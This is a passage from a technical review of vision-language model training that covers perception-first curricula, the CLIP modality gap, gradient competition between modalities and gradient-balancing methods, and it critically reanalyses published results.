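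*LoopVL* uses the opposite schedule for a vision-language model. During reinforcement learning on images, it raises the maximum answer length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, aiming to encourage compact reasoning first and leave room for complex derivations later. It also samples fewer answers per problem as the limit rises, to save computation. But the answers in a smaller group are more likely to be all correct or all wrong, which leaves no advantage to learn from. At a 90% success rate, cutting a group from eight answers to four raises the share of groups with no advantage from 43% to 66%.

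### Perception before reasoning

A vision-language model can fail a geometry problem because it misreads the diagram or because it reasons badly, and a reward based only on the final answer is the same in both cases. Several researchers therefore train perception separately.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Before Reasoning*, tested this on Qwen2.5-VL 7B after a supervised warm-up. They sampled eight answers per problem and first trained perception on the 36,000 problems that the model solved every time. A correctness reward would give no gradient on these, so they rewarded the model's description of the image instead. The reward measured how well the description matched the image and how many keywords it shared with a stronger model's description. They then trained reasoning on 49,000 problems that the model solved one to seven times out of eight.

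| Reinforcement learning after the warm-up | MathVista |
|---|---|
| none | 69.8% |
| perception and reasoning together, all problems | 72.7% |
| reasoning only, all problems | 73.9% |
| reasoning only, partly solved problems | 74.3% |
| perception, then reasoning | 76.0% |

Reasoning training on all problems produced most of the gain, adding 4.1 points to the warm-up model's score. Restricting it to partly solved problems added only another 0.4 points, and training perception first added 1.7 more. MathVista's standard test has 1,000 visual maths questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.4 points. The two-stage run also had more training data than the filtered one. Separating the stages did clearly better than combining both rewards, but none of these runs trained reasoning before perception.

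In *From Seeing to Thinking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the order of three GRPO training stages: perception (90 steps), text-only reasoning (375 steps) and visual reasoning (465 steps). For the perception stage, they kept only questions that the models got wrong from the image but right from a written caption. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks, four on visual maths and four mainly on perception.

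| Training | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 56.7% | 62.2% |
| all data shuffled together | 58.3% | 64.7% |
| perception → text → visual reasoning | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| text → perception → visual reasoning | 59.6% | 65.8% |
| visual reasoning → text → perception | 55.9% | 64.8% |

Wu and colleagues trained the image encoder in the staged runs but froze it in the shuffled run, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of order. For Qwen3-VL, even the reversed order scored slightly above the shuffled run, so some of the staged runs' advantage may come from training the encoder.

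The three staged orders are easier to compare. Whether perception came before or after text-only reasoning made almost no difference. The reversed order was worse for both models and left the smaller one below its starting point. Wu and colleagues conclude that perception has to come before visual reasoning. But both successful orders end with visual reasoning, the skill that half the benchmarks test, so the benefit could come from practising it last. Testing an order such as perception, visual reasoning, then text-only reasoning would help separate these explanations.

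Results from supervised fine-tuning also give little support to the idea that perception must always come first. *Learning When to Look* (2025) trained a model first on text-only reasoning and then on reasoning tied to images, before any reinforcement learning. The model averaged 50.8% on four benchmarks, compared with 47.3% for ordinary one-stage multimodal fine-tuning.

Wu and colleagues also tested difficulty order on Qwen3-VL 8B, measuring each problem's difficulty by the model's success rate over 16 attempts. Across seven benchmarks, the shuffled run averaged 58.6%, and sorting the whole dataset from easy to hard gave 60.4%. Accuracy on DynaMath rose by 13 points, but the average of the other six benchmarks did not improve. Sorting within each of the three stages worked better, raising the overall average from 60.5% to 63.0% and improving scores on most benchmarks.

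This last result is among the best evidence for easy-to-hard order in a vision-language model, but it is hard to reconcile with how GRPO calculates advantages. Each stage began with the problems that the model already solved most reliably. Wu and colleagues sampled five answers per problem. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, all five answers will be correct in 59% of groups, and those groups give no advantage for correctness. The start of each stage may therefore have taught the model little. A run that skipped those problems might have done just as well in fewer steps, but none of the four configurations they compared did so.

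## Why image and text embeddings stay apart in contrastive training

An image encoder usually learns from image–caption pairs before anyone connects it to a language model. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder for images and another for text. Training is meant to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors, called embeddings, but the image embeddings end up in one region of the space and the text embeddings in another. Researchers call this separation the modality gap and usually measure it as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding.

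### Three photographs and three captions

CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a batch has three pairs with these similarities:

| | "a red bus" | "a sleeping dog" | "a birthday cake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the bus | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
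| photo of the dog | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| photo of the cake | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The contrastive loss treats each row as a multiple-choice question about which caption belongs to the photo. With image embeddings x, caption embeddings y and N pairs in the batch, this half of the loss is

L(image→text) = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(x_i·y_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(x_i·y_j/τ) ]

The numerator contains only the matching pair, so training pulls the bus photo towards its own caption. The denominator sums over all three captions, so training also pushes the photo away from the dog and cake captions. The other half of the loss does the same down each column, comparing one caption with all three photos. The full loss is the average of the two halves.

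The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. For the bus photo:

| Temperature | Bus caption | Dog caption | Cake caption | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0% | 0.00005 |

A low temperature also increases the loss for mistakes. If the bus and dog captions swapped similarities, the loss for the bus photo would be 1.4 at τ = 0.1 and 10 at τ = 0.01. CLIP learns its temperature along with its weights, starting at 0.07 and ending at 0.01.

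The loss depends only on differences between similarities, so adding 0.5 to all nine would not change it. At τ = 0.01, a matching pair with a similarity of 0.30 already has almost no loss if the other captions are 0.1 lower. Matching pairs also have low similarity in trained models. In *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) measured an average of only 0.33 for matching pairs from MSCOCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs.

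### A gap that exists before training

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave the first account of the gap between image and text embeddings in *Mind the Gap*. They found that an untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In a randomly initialised image network, the average similarity between pairs of embeddings was 0.99. Different random weights give different cones, even for the same data, so the embeddings from two encoders start out far apart.

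"Mind the Gap" investigated why training does not bring the embeddings together by moving CLIP's image and text embeddings for 5,000 MSCOCO pairs towards or away from each other and measuring the loss. At a temperature of τ = 1/100, the loss was lowest at the original gap of 0.82. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. The paper reproduced this in a simulation with six pairs, two of which were mismatched, so that each image was closer to the other's caption than to its own. Without the mismatch, keeping a gap no longer gave a lower loss.

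In a model trained from scratch at temperature τ = 1/100 with ordinary starting weights, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In a second model, whose text embeddings were rotated onto the image embeddings before training, it grew from 0.04 to 0.75. The starting position therefore affects the size of the gap, but training can also create one.

### Why the gap closes so slowly

Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, analysed the process with gradient flow. They assumed that the two modalities lie in parallel planes, with every image at height γ and every caption at height −γ along one extra dimension. The gap is then at least 2γ. If h_x and h_y are the remaining parts of two embeddings, rescaled to length 1, their similarity is

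(1 − γ²) h_x·h_y − γ²

The final −γ² is the same for every pair, so it cancels. With β = 1/τ, the loss depends on the gap and the temperature only through the product β(1 − γ²). Training can increase this product by closing the gap or by lowering the temperature, and it does both:

dγ/dt = −2βγ G
dβ/dt = β² (1 − γ²) G

Here G is the rate at which the loss falls as the product grows. Dividing one equation by the other removes G, and integrating gives

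β = β₀ √(γ₀/γ) · exp( (γ² − γ₀²)/4 )

If γ falls from 0.4 to 0.1, for example, β rises about 1.9-fold. But once all the pairs match correctly, G shrinks exponentially as β grows. Lowering the temperature thus removes most of the remaining reason to close the gap. Yaras and colleagues proved that the gap at time t is at least of order

1 / (log t)²

This bound falls by a factor of four between steps 100 and 10,000, and takes until step 100 million to fall by another factor of four. The proof assumes that every pair stays correctly matched by some minimum margin and that the starting temperature is low enough.

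Early in training, when most pairs are mismatched, G is negative. Sharp comparisons then increase the loss, so training widens the gap between image and text embeddings and raises the temperature. In all 100 randomly initialised CLIP models, the gap grew over the first ten steps, by about 0.15 on average.

To check the slow phase, the researchers trained a CLIP model on 2,048 MSCOCO pairs for 10,000 steps. From step 100 on, the gap was close to linear in 1/(log t)², even while many pairs were still mismatched. This supports the theory only weakly, because other slowly falling curves would look similar over that range.

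If the temperature is fixed, γ instead shrinks exponentially in a simplified version of the model, at a rate proportional to βe^(−β). This factor is about 0.0005 for τ = 0.1 but 4 × 10⁻⁴² for τ = 0.01, so a fixed temperature helps only if it is high enough.

### Testing the rival explanations

Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) proved in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that the contrastive loss itself does not produce the gap when the encoders are ideal, contrary to what other researchers have argued. The loss is lowest when each image has the same embedding as its caption and the pairs are spread evenly over the sphere, which leaves no gap. The gap at the lowest loss is still zero when each modality is confined to a cone, so narrow cones alone do not explain it either.

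Real encoders can produce separate sets of embeddings even when they start with the same weights. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, trained two image encoders with the same design and starting weights on differently distorted copies of handwritten digits. At a temperature (τ) of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings moved 0.75 apart, and a simple classifier could always identify which encoder produced an embedding. At temperatures of 0.09 and above, the distance was about 0.07 and the classifier did little better than guessing.

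This is strong evidence that a gap can form without separate starting positions or two kinds of data. It also suggests that "the loss itself" and "mismatched pairs" are largely the same explanation. An imperfect encoder will always rank some pairs wrongly, and at a low temperature each error increases the loss by roughly the difference between the wrong and right similarities divided by τ. If the encoder cannot correct the ranking, it can still reduce the loss by making all the similarities more alike. Moving the modalities apart does this, because the factor 1 − γ² shrinks every difference.

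Yi and colleagues report two other explanations for the gap. Schrodi and others (2025) attribute it to unequal information, since a caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph. The digit experiment shows that a gap can form without unequal information. But when a caption fits several photographs, some ranking errors are unavoidable, so unequal information may well widen the gap in real data. Shi and others (2023) attribute the gap to too little training. The slow rate found by Yaras and colleagues partly supports this explanation, although it also means that no practical amount of extra training would close the gap.

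Yi and colleagues attribute the gap to dimension collapse, in which embeddings use fewer dimensions than are available. If images and captions collapse into different hyperplanes, the loss is lowest when the angle between the modalities equals the smallest possible angle between those hyperplanes. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues dispute that collapse is the original cause in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026). They started with two tight clusters of points, each spread equally in all directions, and a gap remained after they applied gradient descent directly to the points.

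Chowers and colleagues proved that the first updates flatten the image and text clusters along the line joining them. Once both clusters are flat and the pushes and pulls on every point balance, the gradient along that line is zero, so training leaves the clusters apart along it while aligning them in all other directions. Yi and colleagues take the collapse as given and work out the best arrangement. The two results are compatible if training causes the collapse, and Chowers and colleagues show one way it can.

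Low temperature is the most common factor in these experiments. Liang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning CLIP at a temperature of 0.1 or 1 closed or greatly reduced the gap between image and text embeddings, while low temperatures did not.

### Does closing the gap help?

Yaras and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on MSCOCO and tried several ways to reduce the gap, including high or rising temperatures and swapping parts of the image and text embeddings during training. In the table, retrieval means ranking the right image first for a caption, or the right caption first for an image. The last column shows how well a simple classifier trained on the image embeddings recognises the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

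| Temperature | Gap | Image retrieval | Caption retrieval | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learned | 0.29 | 68.2% | 78.4% | 65.6% |
| fixed at 0.01 | 0.67 | 69.9% | 80.7% | 69.4% |
| fixed at 0.04 | 0.12 | 73.4% | 82.7% | 62.0% |
| fixed at 0.07 | 0.03 | 75.5% | 82.9% | 49.6% |
| fixed at 0.1 | 0.02 | 66.6% | 73.6% | 48.3% |
| fixed at 0.4 | 0.01 | 6.9% | 8.7% | 38.0% |
| rising from 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.09 | 75.7% | 85.3% | 67.5% |

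They conclude that a smaller gap improves retrieval. The rising schedule is a promising remedy, since it gave the best retrieval without hurting the classifier. But the gap alone cannot explain the retrieval results. Fixing the temperature at 0.01 more than doubled the gap compared with the learned temperature, yet retrieval improved slightly. At 0.4, the gap almost vanished and retrieval collapsed. Temperature also changes how strongly the model separates similar items, which may matter more than the gap.

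Mager and colleagues reduced the gap without a high temperature. Their method, xNCE, swaps the image and caption embeddings of some pairs in each batch, so some of the wrong answers come from the same modality as the query. Moving the modalities apart then no longer reduces the penalty for errors. When they fine-tuned CLIP on MSCOCO and swapped 1% of pairs, the gap was 0.12, compared with 0.88 for the standard loss. The smaller gap did not change caption retrieval, which was 75.8% in both cases.

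Accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, was 54.0% with xNCE and 51.9% with the standard loss. Both fine-tuned models had probably lost some of their original ability, since Yi and colleagues measured 63.3% for a CLIP model with coarser image patches and no fine-tuning. The gain may therefore only mean that xNCE did less damage than the standard loss.

Researchers can also change the embeddings after training. For ordinary retrieval, a constant offset between the modalities should hardly matter, because all the candidates are on the same side of the gap. Chowers and colleagues used this fact to close the gap by moving the captions only in directions perpendicular to the differences between captions, which changes an image's squared distance to every caption by the same amount. Accuracy stayed the same, and the models became less likely to change their answers when the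 researchers added noise or stored the embeddings less precisely.

Cruder edits can reduce accuracy. When Yi and colleagues shifted one modality towards the other and rescaled the embeddings to length 1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.0% to 81.0%. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) compared four such edits on CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model from Google. Subtracting each modality's average and rescaling raised classification accuracy by 2.5 points, but deleting the main direction of the gap and rescaling lowered it by 9.1 points. The second edit lowered accuracy because it stretches each embedding by a different amount, which changes the ranking.

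Closing the gap helps most when a single search covers both images and texts. If the gap remains, a search with a text query tends to rank all the texts above all the images. On MixBench, a test with images, texts and combined documents, subtracting the average embeddings raised a ranking score from 0.45 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. In another of Sharma and Saxena's tests, the score rose from almost zero to 0.24, but the low starting score exaggerates the problem because only items from the opposite modality counted as correct.

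Grassucci and colleagues found a similar split between tasks when they added two terms to the loss, one that pulls matching pairs together and one that spreads their midpoints over the sphere. On MSCOCO, the gap between image and text embeddings fell from 0.47 to 0.03 and a clustering score rose from 13.0 to 23.6, but retrieval fell from 74.6% to 70.3%. A fixed temperature reduced the gap to 0.12 but left the clustering score at 13.0, so the clustering gain probably came from better alignment of individual pairs as well as from a smaller gap.

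Of these experiments, the captioning test comes closest to the setup of a vision-language model. A text decoder trained with the new loss scored 160.9 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, compared with 153.2 for the standard loss. This does not show that a gap in the encoder holds back a model such as Qwen3-VL, because a projector can remove a constant offset by adding a fixed vector to its output. Any separation between image and text tokens inside the language backbone has to be measured there.

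## How images and text compete for gradient updates

Once image and text vectors enter the language backbone, they share its weights, so each update has to work for both. Researchers often call this competition, but the term covers three different problems. One modality's gradient may be much larger than the other's, the two gradients may point in opposing directions, or the model may be able to predict the answer from the text alone, which leaves almost no gradient for the image.

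### Two gradients on the same weights

Suppose a model has two shared parameters, and the gradient of its text loss is g_T = (3, 0) while the gradient of its image loss is g_I = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −3 and their cosine is −0.71. A negative inner product is called gradient conflict, because a small gradient step on either loss alone raises the other. Ordinary training adds the two gradients to get (2, 1) and steps in the opposite direction. For a small learning rate η, this lowers the text loss by about 6η and raises the image loss by about η.

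A method called PCGrad, or gradient surgery, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g_T − (g_T·g_I / ‖g_I‖²) g_I = (1.5, 1.5)
g_I − (g_I·g_T / ‖g_T‖²) g_T = (0, 1)

The sum is now (1.5, 2.5), which lowers the text loss by 4.5η and the image loss by η. The total falls by 5.5η, compared with 5η before, only because the new step is longer. At the original length, it would fall by 4.2η. For a given step length, the plain sum always reduces the total loss fastest, so projection slows this reduction to help the modality that the plain sum disadvantages.

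Conflict is also normal late in training. At a minimum of the total loss, the two gradients cancel, so their cosine is exactly −1 unless both are zero.

Gradients of different sizes can make one loss fall faster than the other even when they don't conflict. If the text gradient is (3, 0) and the image gradient is (0, 1), a joint step lowers the text loss by 9η and the image loss by only η.

Projection and rescaling help little when the model can predict the answer from the text alone. If a model answers "yellow" with probability 0.95 whenever a question mentions a banana, the gradient with respect to that token's output score is 5% of its largest possible size, and little of that trains the model to use the image.

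### Why one modality can come first

Joint training can also pass through a long phase in which the model uses only one modality. The two-layer linear network shows how. Suppose text and images each have their own branch, and the network adds the two outputs at the end. Let a and b be the strengths it has learned so far for text and images, let s_a and s_b measure how strongly each input varies with the answer, and let ρ be the correlation between the two inputs. If both inputs have a variance of 1, gradient flow gives

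τ da/dt = 2a (s_a − a − ρb)
τ db/dt = 2b (s_b − b − ρa)

As with two patterns in a single input, the one with the larger s is learned first. Suppose s_a = 1 for text and s_b = 0.8 for images. Once the network has learned the text pattern, a is 1 and the growth rate of b falls from 2 × 0.8 to 2 × (0.8 − ρ), because the text already explains part of what the image could have explained. With very small starting weights, the delay is as follows:

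| Correlation between text and image | Remaining image signal | Time to learn the image, relative to text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 5 |

In every row, the image predicts nearly as well as the text, but the more the two overlap, the longer the network takes to start using the image.

Zhang and others worked this out for deep linear networks, and Vo, Fayek and Nguyen (2026), in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, cite their result that the length of the phase depends on depth and starting weights. The deeper the layer at which the branches meet, the longer the phase lasts. Layers after the meeting point are shared, so the text has already trained them by the time the image starts to matter. If the branches meet at the first layer, the image needs only one new weight, whose gradient contains a shared weight that is already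 large, and there is no separate wait. (Work on this topic calls a deep meeting point "late fusion", which has nothing to do with when images enter training.)

The bias can become permanent when a network has more parameters than training examples. The text branch can then fit every training answer, including the noise, and once no error remains, the image branch gets no gradient. *Modality Competition* (2022) gives an earlier theory of how joint training can do worse than the best network trained on a single modality.

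A late-fusion vision-language model starts with a backbone that has already learned a great deal from text. The backbone's weights are not tiny, so the image path does not have to wait for them to grow before it can learn. But the image path can learn only from the error that remains after the backbone's text training, which may be one reason such models often make weak use of vision.

### Conflict by layer

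The clearest measurements of direction come from unified models, which generate images as well as text. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-X*, took an early checkpoint of a transformer that shared all its weights between modalities. They averaged its gradients over about 2 million tokens, once for text-only data and once for image–text pairs. Even two random halves of the same data give somewhat different gradients, so they used the cosine between two such halves as a baseline:

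conflict = baseline cosine − cosine between text and image–text gradients

A high score means that the gradients are less alike than expected, but they don't necessarily oppose each other. For example, a layer with a baseline of 0.8 and a cross-modal cosine of 0.3 would score 0.5, even though a gradient step that improves the model on one kind of data would still improve it on the other.

The scores were highest in the first and last layers and lower in the middle. Hao and colleagues attribute this to differences between the statistics of image and text tokens. Their model represents an image as 1,024 discrete tokens, which are much harder to predict from the preceding ones than words are in English, German or Chinese. The outer layers process these differences directly, while the middle layers work with more abstract content.

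Uni-X has separate image and text layers at both ends and shared layers in the middle. The Uni-X paper compares this design with others by training each on 28 billion tokens, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with 28 layers.

| Design | MMLU (text) | GenEval (image generation) | MMBench (image questions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all layers shared | 50.0 | 33.6 | 30.3 | 38.0 |
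| extra expert for image tokens | 50.3 | 42.8 | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| Uni-X, first 9 and last 5 layers separate | 50.1 | 43.3 | 31.5 | 41.6 |
| Uni-X, first 3 and last 11 separate | 50.0 | 32.9 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Uni-X (9 and 5), loss on prompts too | 48.5 | 34.8 | 29.8 | 37.7 |

Almost all of the gain is in image generation. Uni-X also has 2.3 billion parameters in total, although each token still uses 1.5 billion. Extra parameters alone are not enough, since a design that duplicated the entire transformer for image tokens had 3 billion and averaged only 34.6. But the table does not show that less conflict caused the improvement. The simple extra expert did nearly as well, and moving six of the separate layers from the front to the back removed the benefit.

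The last row shows an effect as large as the architecture's. For image–text pairs, Hao and colleagues normally computed the loss only on the output, so the 1,024 image tokens in a captioning example contributed no loss. Without this masking, the image tokens dominate the gradient because they far outnumber the caption's roughly 120 text tokens. Masking them added 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for separating the layers.

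Sharing made no difference to MMLU in this test, but perplexity can show smaller effects on language. In August 2026, researchers at Meta reported that sharing all parameters between modalities worsened language perplexity by 0.272, while giving each modality its own feed-forward layers improved it by 0.211. So adding images does not have to harm a model's language. Separate feed-forward layers normally add parameters, though, so part of the gain may again come from the extra parameters rather than from reduced competition.

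### Longer vectors for images than for text

Activations can also be imbalanced. In *The Unseen Bias*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured the vectors that enter the backbones of four vision-language models.

| Model | Mean length of image vectors | Mean length of text vectors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.0 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.9 | 0.86 | 66 |
| Kimi-VL | 4.8 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
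| GLM-4.1V | 4.6 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

This is a different phenomenon from the modality gap in CLIP, where every embedding has length 1.

One might expect long image vectors to dominate, but in most current transformers they change more slowly. Each block normalises its input before processing it and then adds the result to the original vector:

h ← h + F( Norm(h) )

Because of the normalisation, the size of the added vector does not depend on the length of h. If it has length C and makes an angle φ with h, it rotates h by an angle θ, where

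tan θ = C sin φ / ( ‖h‖ + C cos φ )

With C = 1 and a right angle, a LLaVA-1.5 text vector turns by 43 degrees and an image vector by only 1.4 degrees. The image vectors in all four models changed direction more slowly from layer to layer, and the difference was greatest in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, as the formula predicts. Ovis 2.5 is a counter-example because its image vectors are 46 times as long as its text vectors, yet both change direction at about the same rate. Ovis takes its image vectors from a fixed visual vocabulary. Li and colleagues suggest that this may prevent the problem, but they did not test that explanation.

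Li and colleagues add a normalisation layer after the projector to shrink image vectors to the length of text vectors. For Qwen2.5 7B, the layer multiplies each component by about 0.013. The same factor multiplies the gradient passed back to the projector, so correcting the activations creates a gradient imbalance. They therefore tried scaling the gradient back up.

With Llama 3.2 3B as the backbone, normalisation alone raised the average over nine benchmarks from 59.0 to 62.0, and adding the gradient correction reduced the gain slightly. With Qwen2.5 7B, normalisation alone lowered MMBench from 76.8 to 75.6, while adding the correction raised it to 77.7. The largest improvement was on MMLU, which rose by 8 points for Llama. Because MMLU contains no images, image vectors cannot slow anything down during the test. A more likely explanation is that training with shorter image vectors did less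 damage to the backbone's knowledge, a useful effect that the rotation argument does not predict.

### Answers that need the image

Lee and Hwang approach the problem through the training data. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, define the visual information gain of an answer as the amount by which the image lowers its loss:

gain = loss(answer | question) − loss(answer | question, image)

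The loss without an image is computed using a blurred copy of the image. Both losses are measured after projector alignment and before instruction tuning, and a token's gain is its loss with the blurred copy minus its loss with the sharp image. If the probability of "red" is 0.25 with a blurred bus and 0.9 with the sharp one, the gain is 1.28. In one example from LLaVA-1.5's training data, "white" had a gain of 3.59, so it was 36 times as probable with the sharp image as with the blurred copy. The gain for "the" was 0.03.

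The measure is lower when the image doesn't match the text. For example, the sentence "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl" had a gain of 0.92 with the matching photograph, 0.41 with an image of a cat that was not white, and −0.52 with an image of a dog.

For instruction tuning, Lee and Hwang kept the 70% of image examples with the highest gain. In those examples, they computed the loss only on tokens whose gain was above the same cut-off. The other tokens stayed in the input, so the model still received complete sentences. They left text-only examples unchanged. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The last two columns measure how often the model describes things that are not in the image, so lower is better.

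| Training data | LLaVA-W | MMBench | CHAIR | MMHal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 59.0 | 65.5 | 52.9 | 71.3 |
| random 70% of examples | 56.9 | 56.0 | 54.9 | 74.5 |
| top 70% of examples | 58.1 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 68.1 |
| top 70%, high-gain tokens only | 61.2 | 66.3 | 49.1 | 61.8 |

The paper states that selecting examples alone beat the full dataset on all four tests, but in its results the model scored lower on LLaVA-W and MMBench than with the full dataset. Most of the benefit on those two tests came from selecting tokens. This would make sense if articles and prepositions normally make up a large share of the averaged loss, since removing them leaves more of each update for words like "white". The comparison has no run that removes random tokens, so it cannot show how much of the benefit depends on which tokens are removed.

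LLaVA-1.5 13B improved on every reported test when trained with the loss computed on only 21% of the answer tokens. This selective training also made the 7B model less likely to follow a caption that contradicted the image, and its MMLU score barely changed (51.4, compared with 51.7). The method addresses a cause that gradient surgery cannot, because it changes which predictions produce a gradient.

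### Does less conflict make a better model?

Many proposals for unified models assume that reducing gradient conflict will improve both image understanding and image generation. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding—Generation Trade-off?* by training small transformers on scenes made of coloured rectangles in a 5 × 5 grid. The models had to use the same weights to draw a scene from a description and to answer questions about it. The 63 training runs covered every combination of seven methods for merging the two tasks' gradients, three data mixtures and three random seeds.

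The researchers measured conflict a quarter of the way through training and compared it with the final average of the two accuracies. Among their main measures, the strongest correlation was 0.145 in size, and its confidence interval included zero. In one of the six transformer blocks, the correlation reached 0.36 and its interval excluded zero, but with so many layers and measures, this result could be due to chance. With 63 runs, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.36 or more, so a weak relationship is still possible.

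Removing all of the conflict by projection changed the final score by −0.002, while runs that differed only in their random seed varied by 0.037. However, the two gradients were almost at right angles before the intervention, so the average size of the conflict was only 0.005. The experiment is good evidence that projection is useless when conflict is negligible, but much weaker evidence about a model whose gradients have a cosine of −0.7.

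One optimiser left all nine of its models unable to draw a single object correctly, but conflict measures did not reveal the failure. The two gradients had an average cosine of 0.002, compared with 0.001 for ordinary training. Another failure came from MGDA, a method designed to reconcile competing objectives by finding the shortest weighted average of their gradients. It gave nearly all the weight to generation because the generation gradient was much smaller. Generation became perfect, but accuracy on questions fell from 63% to 39%.

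The ratio of gradient sizes had a correlation of −0.65 with the final score across all checkpoints, but it mostly separated models that had failed at generation from those that had mastered it. Among the models that had mastered it, the correlation was 0.02. The ordinary training loss was a better guide to the final score, with a correlation of −0.93 at the end of training and −0.42 a quarter of the way through.

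These models had 3.2 to 6.7 million parameters and were trained without photographs, so the numbers may not apply to large models. But Jiang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rao and Rachuri of Janus-Pro, a unified model of practical size. Seven training strategies and two later corrections all changed the conflict in that model, but none improved image generation.

### Forcing the gradients to be equal

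*Reassessing Global Gradient-Norm Imbalance in BLIP Fine-Tuning Across Physical Domains* (Naseer, Azhar and Mahapatra, 2026) compares gradient sizes within BLIP, an image-captioning model with a trainable encoder and text decoder. The model was fine-tuned on underwater photographs, aerial images and medical scans. Both parts were trained on the same captioning loss, so their gradients differed in size but their objectives didn't compete. At the start of joint training, the decoder's gradient was about four to nine times as large per parameter as the encoder's.

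One method rescaled the two gradients to the same average size at every step. Another, staged training, updated only the encoder for two epochs before unfreezing the decoder. The table gives BLEU-4 scores averaged over three seeds. BLEU-4 measures overlap with human captions.

| Fine-tuning method | Underwater | Aerial | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| learning rate 10⁻⁴ | 0.242 | 0.446 | 0.0215 |
| learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 0.284 | 0.479 | 0.0238 |
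| higher rate, then lower | 0.278 | 0.479 | 0.0244 |
| staged | 0.292 | 0.470 | 0.0221 |
| equal gradients, rate 10⁻⁵ | 0.304 | 0.468 | 0.0241 |

Equal gradients gave the best result on underwater photographs but came fourth of five on aerial images. (The abstract calls this the worst result for full fine-tuning, but the higher learning rate did worse.) Just lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ improved every score and brought the gradients closer to balance. Staged training never came first. The decoder's gradient surged when it was unfrozen, so the second stage did not begin with balanced gradients.

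Naseer and colleagues suggest that forcing a balance between images and text helps most when ordinary training ends up far from balanced, as it did on the underwater images. Three datasets are too few to establish this, and the rescaling also changes the overall size of the gradient.

Equalising gradient sizes is also unlikely to help much because all these runs used AdamW, which divides each parameter's averaged gradient by its recent typical size. If the decoder's gradients are always nine times as large as the encoder's, the factor of nine cancels, and both parts move at about the same speed. Rescaling then matters only if the scaling factor changes between steps. The factor cancels because the encoder and decoder have separate parameters. Where text and images share weights, their gradients are added before AdamW normalises them, so the larger one still dominates.

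The same study found a more basic fault in a widely copied setting for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The setting attaches these matrices to layers named "query" and "value". BLIP's text decoder has layers with those names, but its image encoder uses different ones, so the setting trained nothing in the encoder and produced no warning. Adding the encoder's layer names raised BLEU-4 on all three datasets, including by 0.016 on underwater images and 0.020 on aerial ones. Checking whether the encoder receives any updates is easier than measuring the balance of updates between images and text, and in this case it was more useful.

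### Where balancing still helps

The strongest case for gradient balancing comes from small classifiers with a separate encoder for each modality, especially when one encoder learns much faster than the other. In CREMA-D, a dataset for recognising emotions from sound and video, sound usually dominates. Vo's team trained a simple classifier (a probe) on each encoder's output. The probes' gradients never reach the encoders, so each probe's accuracy measures how good its encoder is, regardless of how much the joint classifier relies on that encoder. The method then multiplies the weaker encoder's gradient by up to 2.

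| Training on CREMA-D | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ordinary joint training | 61.6% |
| reducing the stronger modality's gradient | 69.1% |
| also boosting the weaker modality's gradient | 71.5% |

Most of the gain came from the older technique of holding back the stronger modality. That technique can hurt performance when the modalities are already fairly balanced. The combined method scored 1.7 points below ordinary training on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips with sound, and 0.6 points below it on detecting sarcasm in posts with images. Boosting alone did best on all four datasets with little imbalance.

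Vo and colleagues argue that the boost fades as the modalities become balanced. Their formula makes this doubtful, because it divides each modality's shortfall by the largest shortfall:

w = (best accuracy − own accuracy) / (best accuracy − worst accuracy + ε)

With two modalities and a tiny ε, the weaker one gets a w of almost 1 whether it trails by 1 point or by 30. The boost is therefore close to all-or-nothing, although averaging over time makes it more gradual.

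On two sentiment datasets, where text alone is nearly sufficient, the combined method did no better than the best existing approach. The sentiment models used Adam, which largely cancels a steady boost to a separate encoder's gradients, while the CREMA-D models used plain SGD. This may explain part of the difference in results. It also makes a similar gain less likely in large vision-language models, which developers usually train with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The study did not test a model of this kind on any of its eight datasets.

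## When images should enter pretraining

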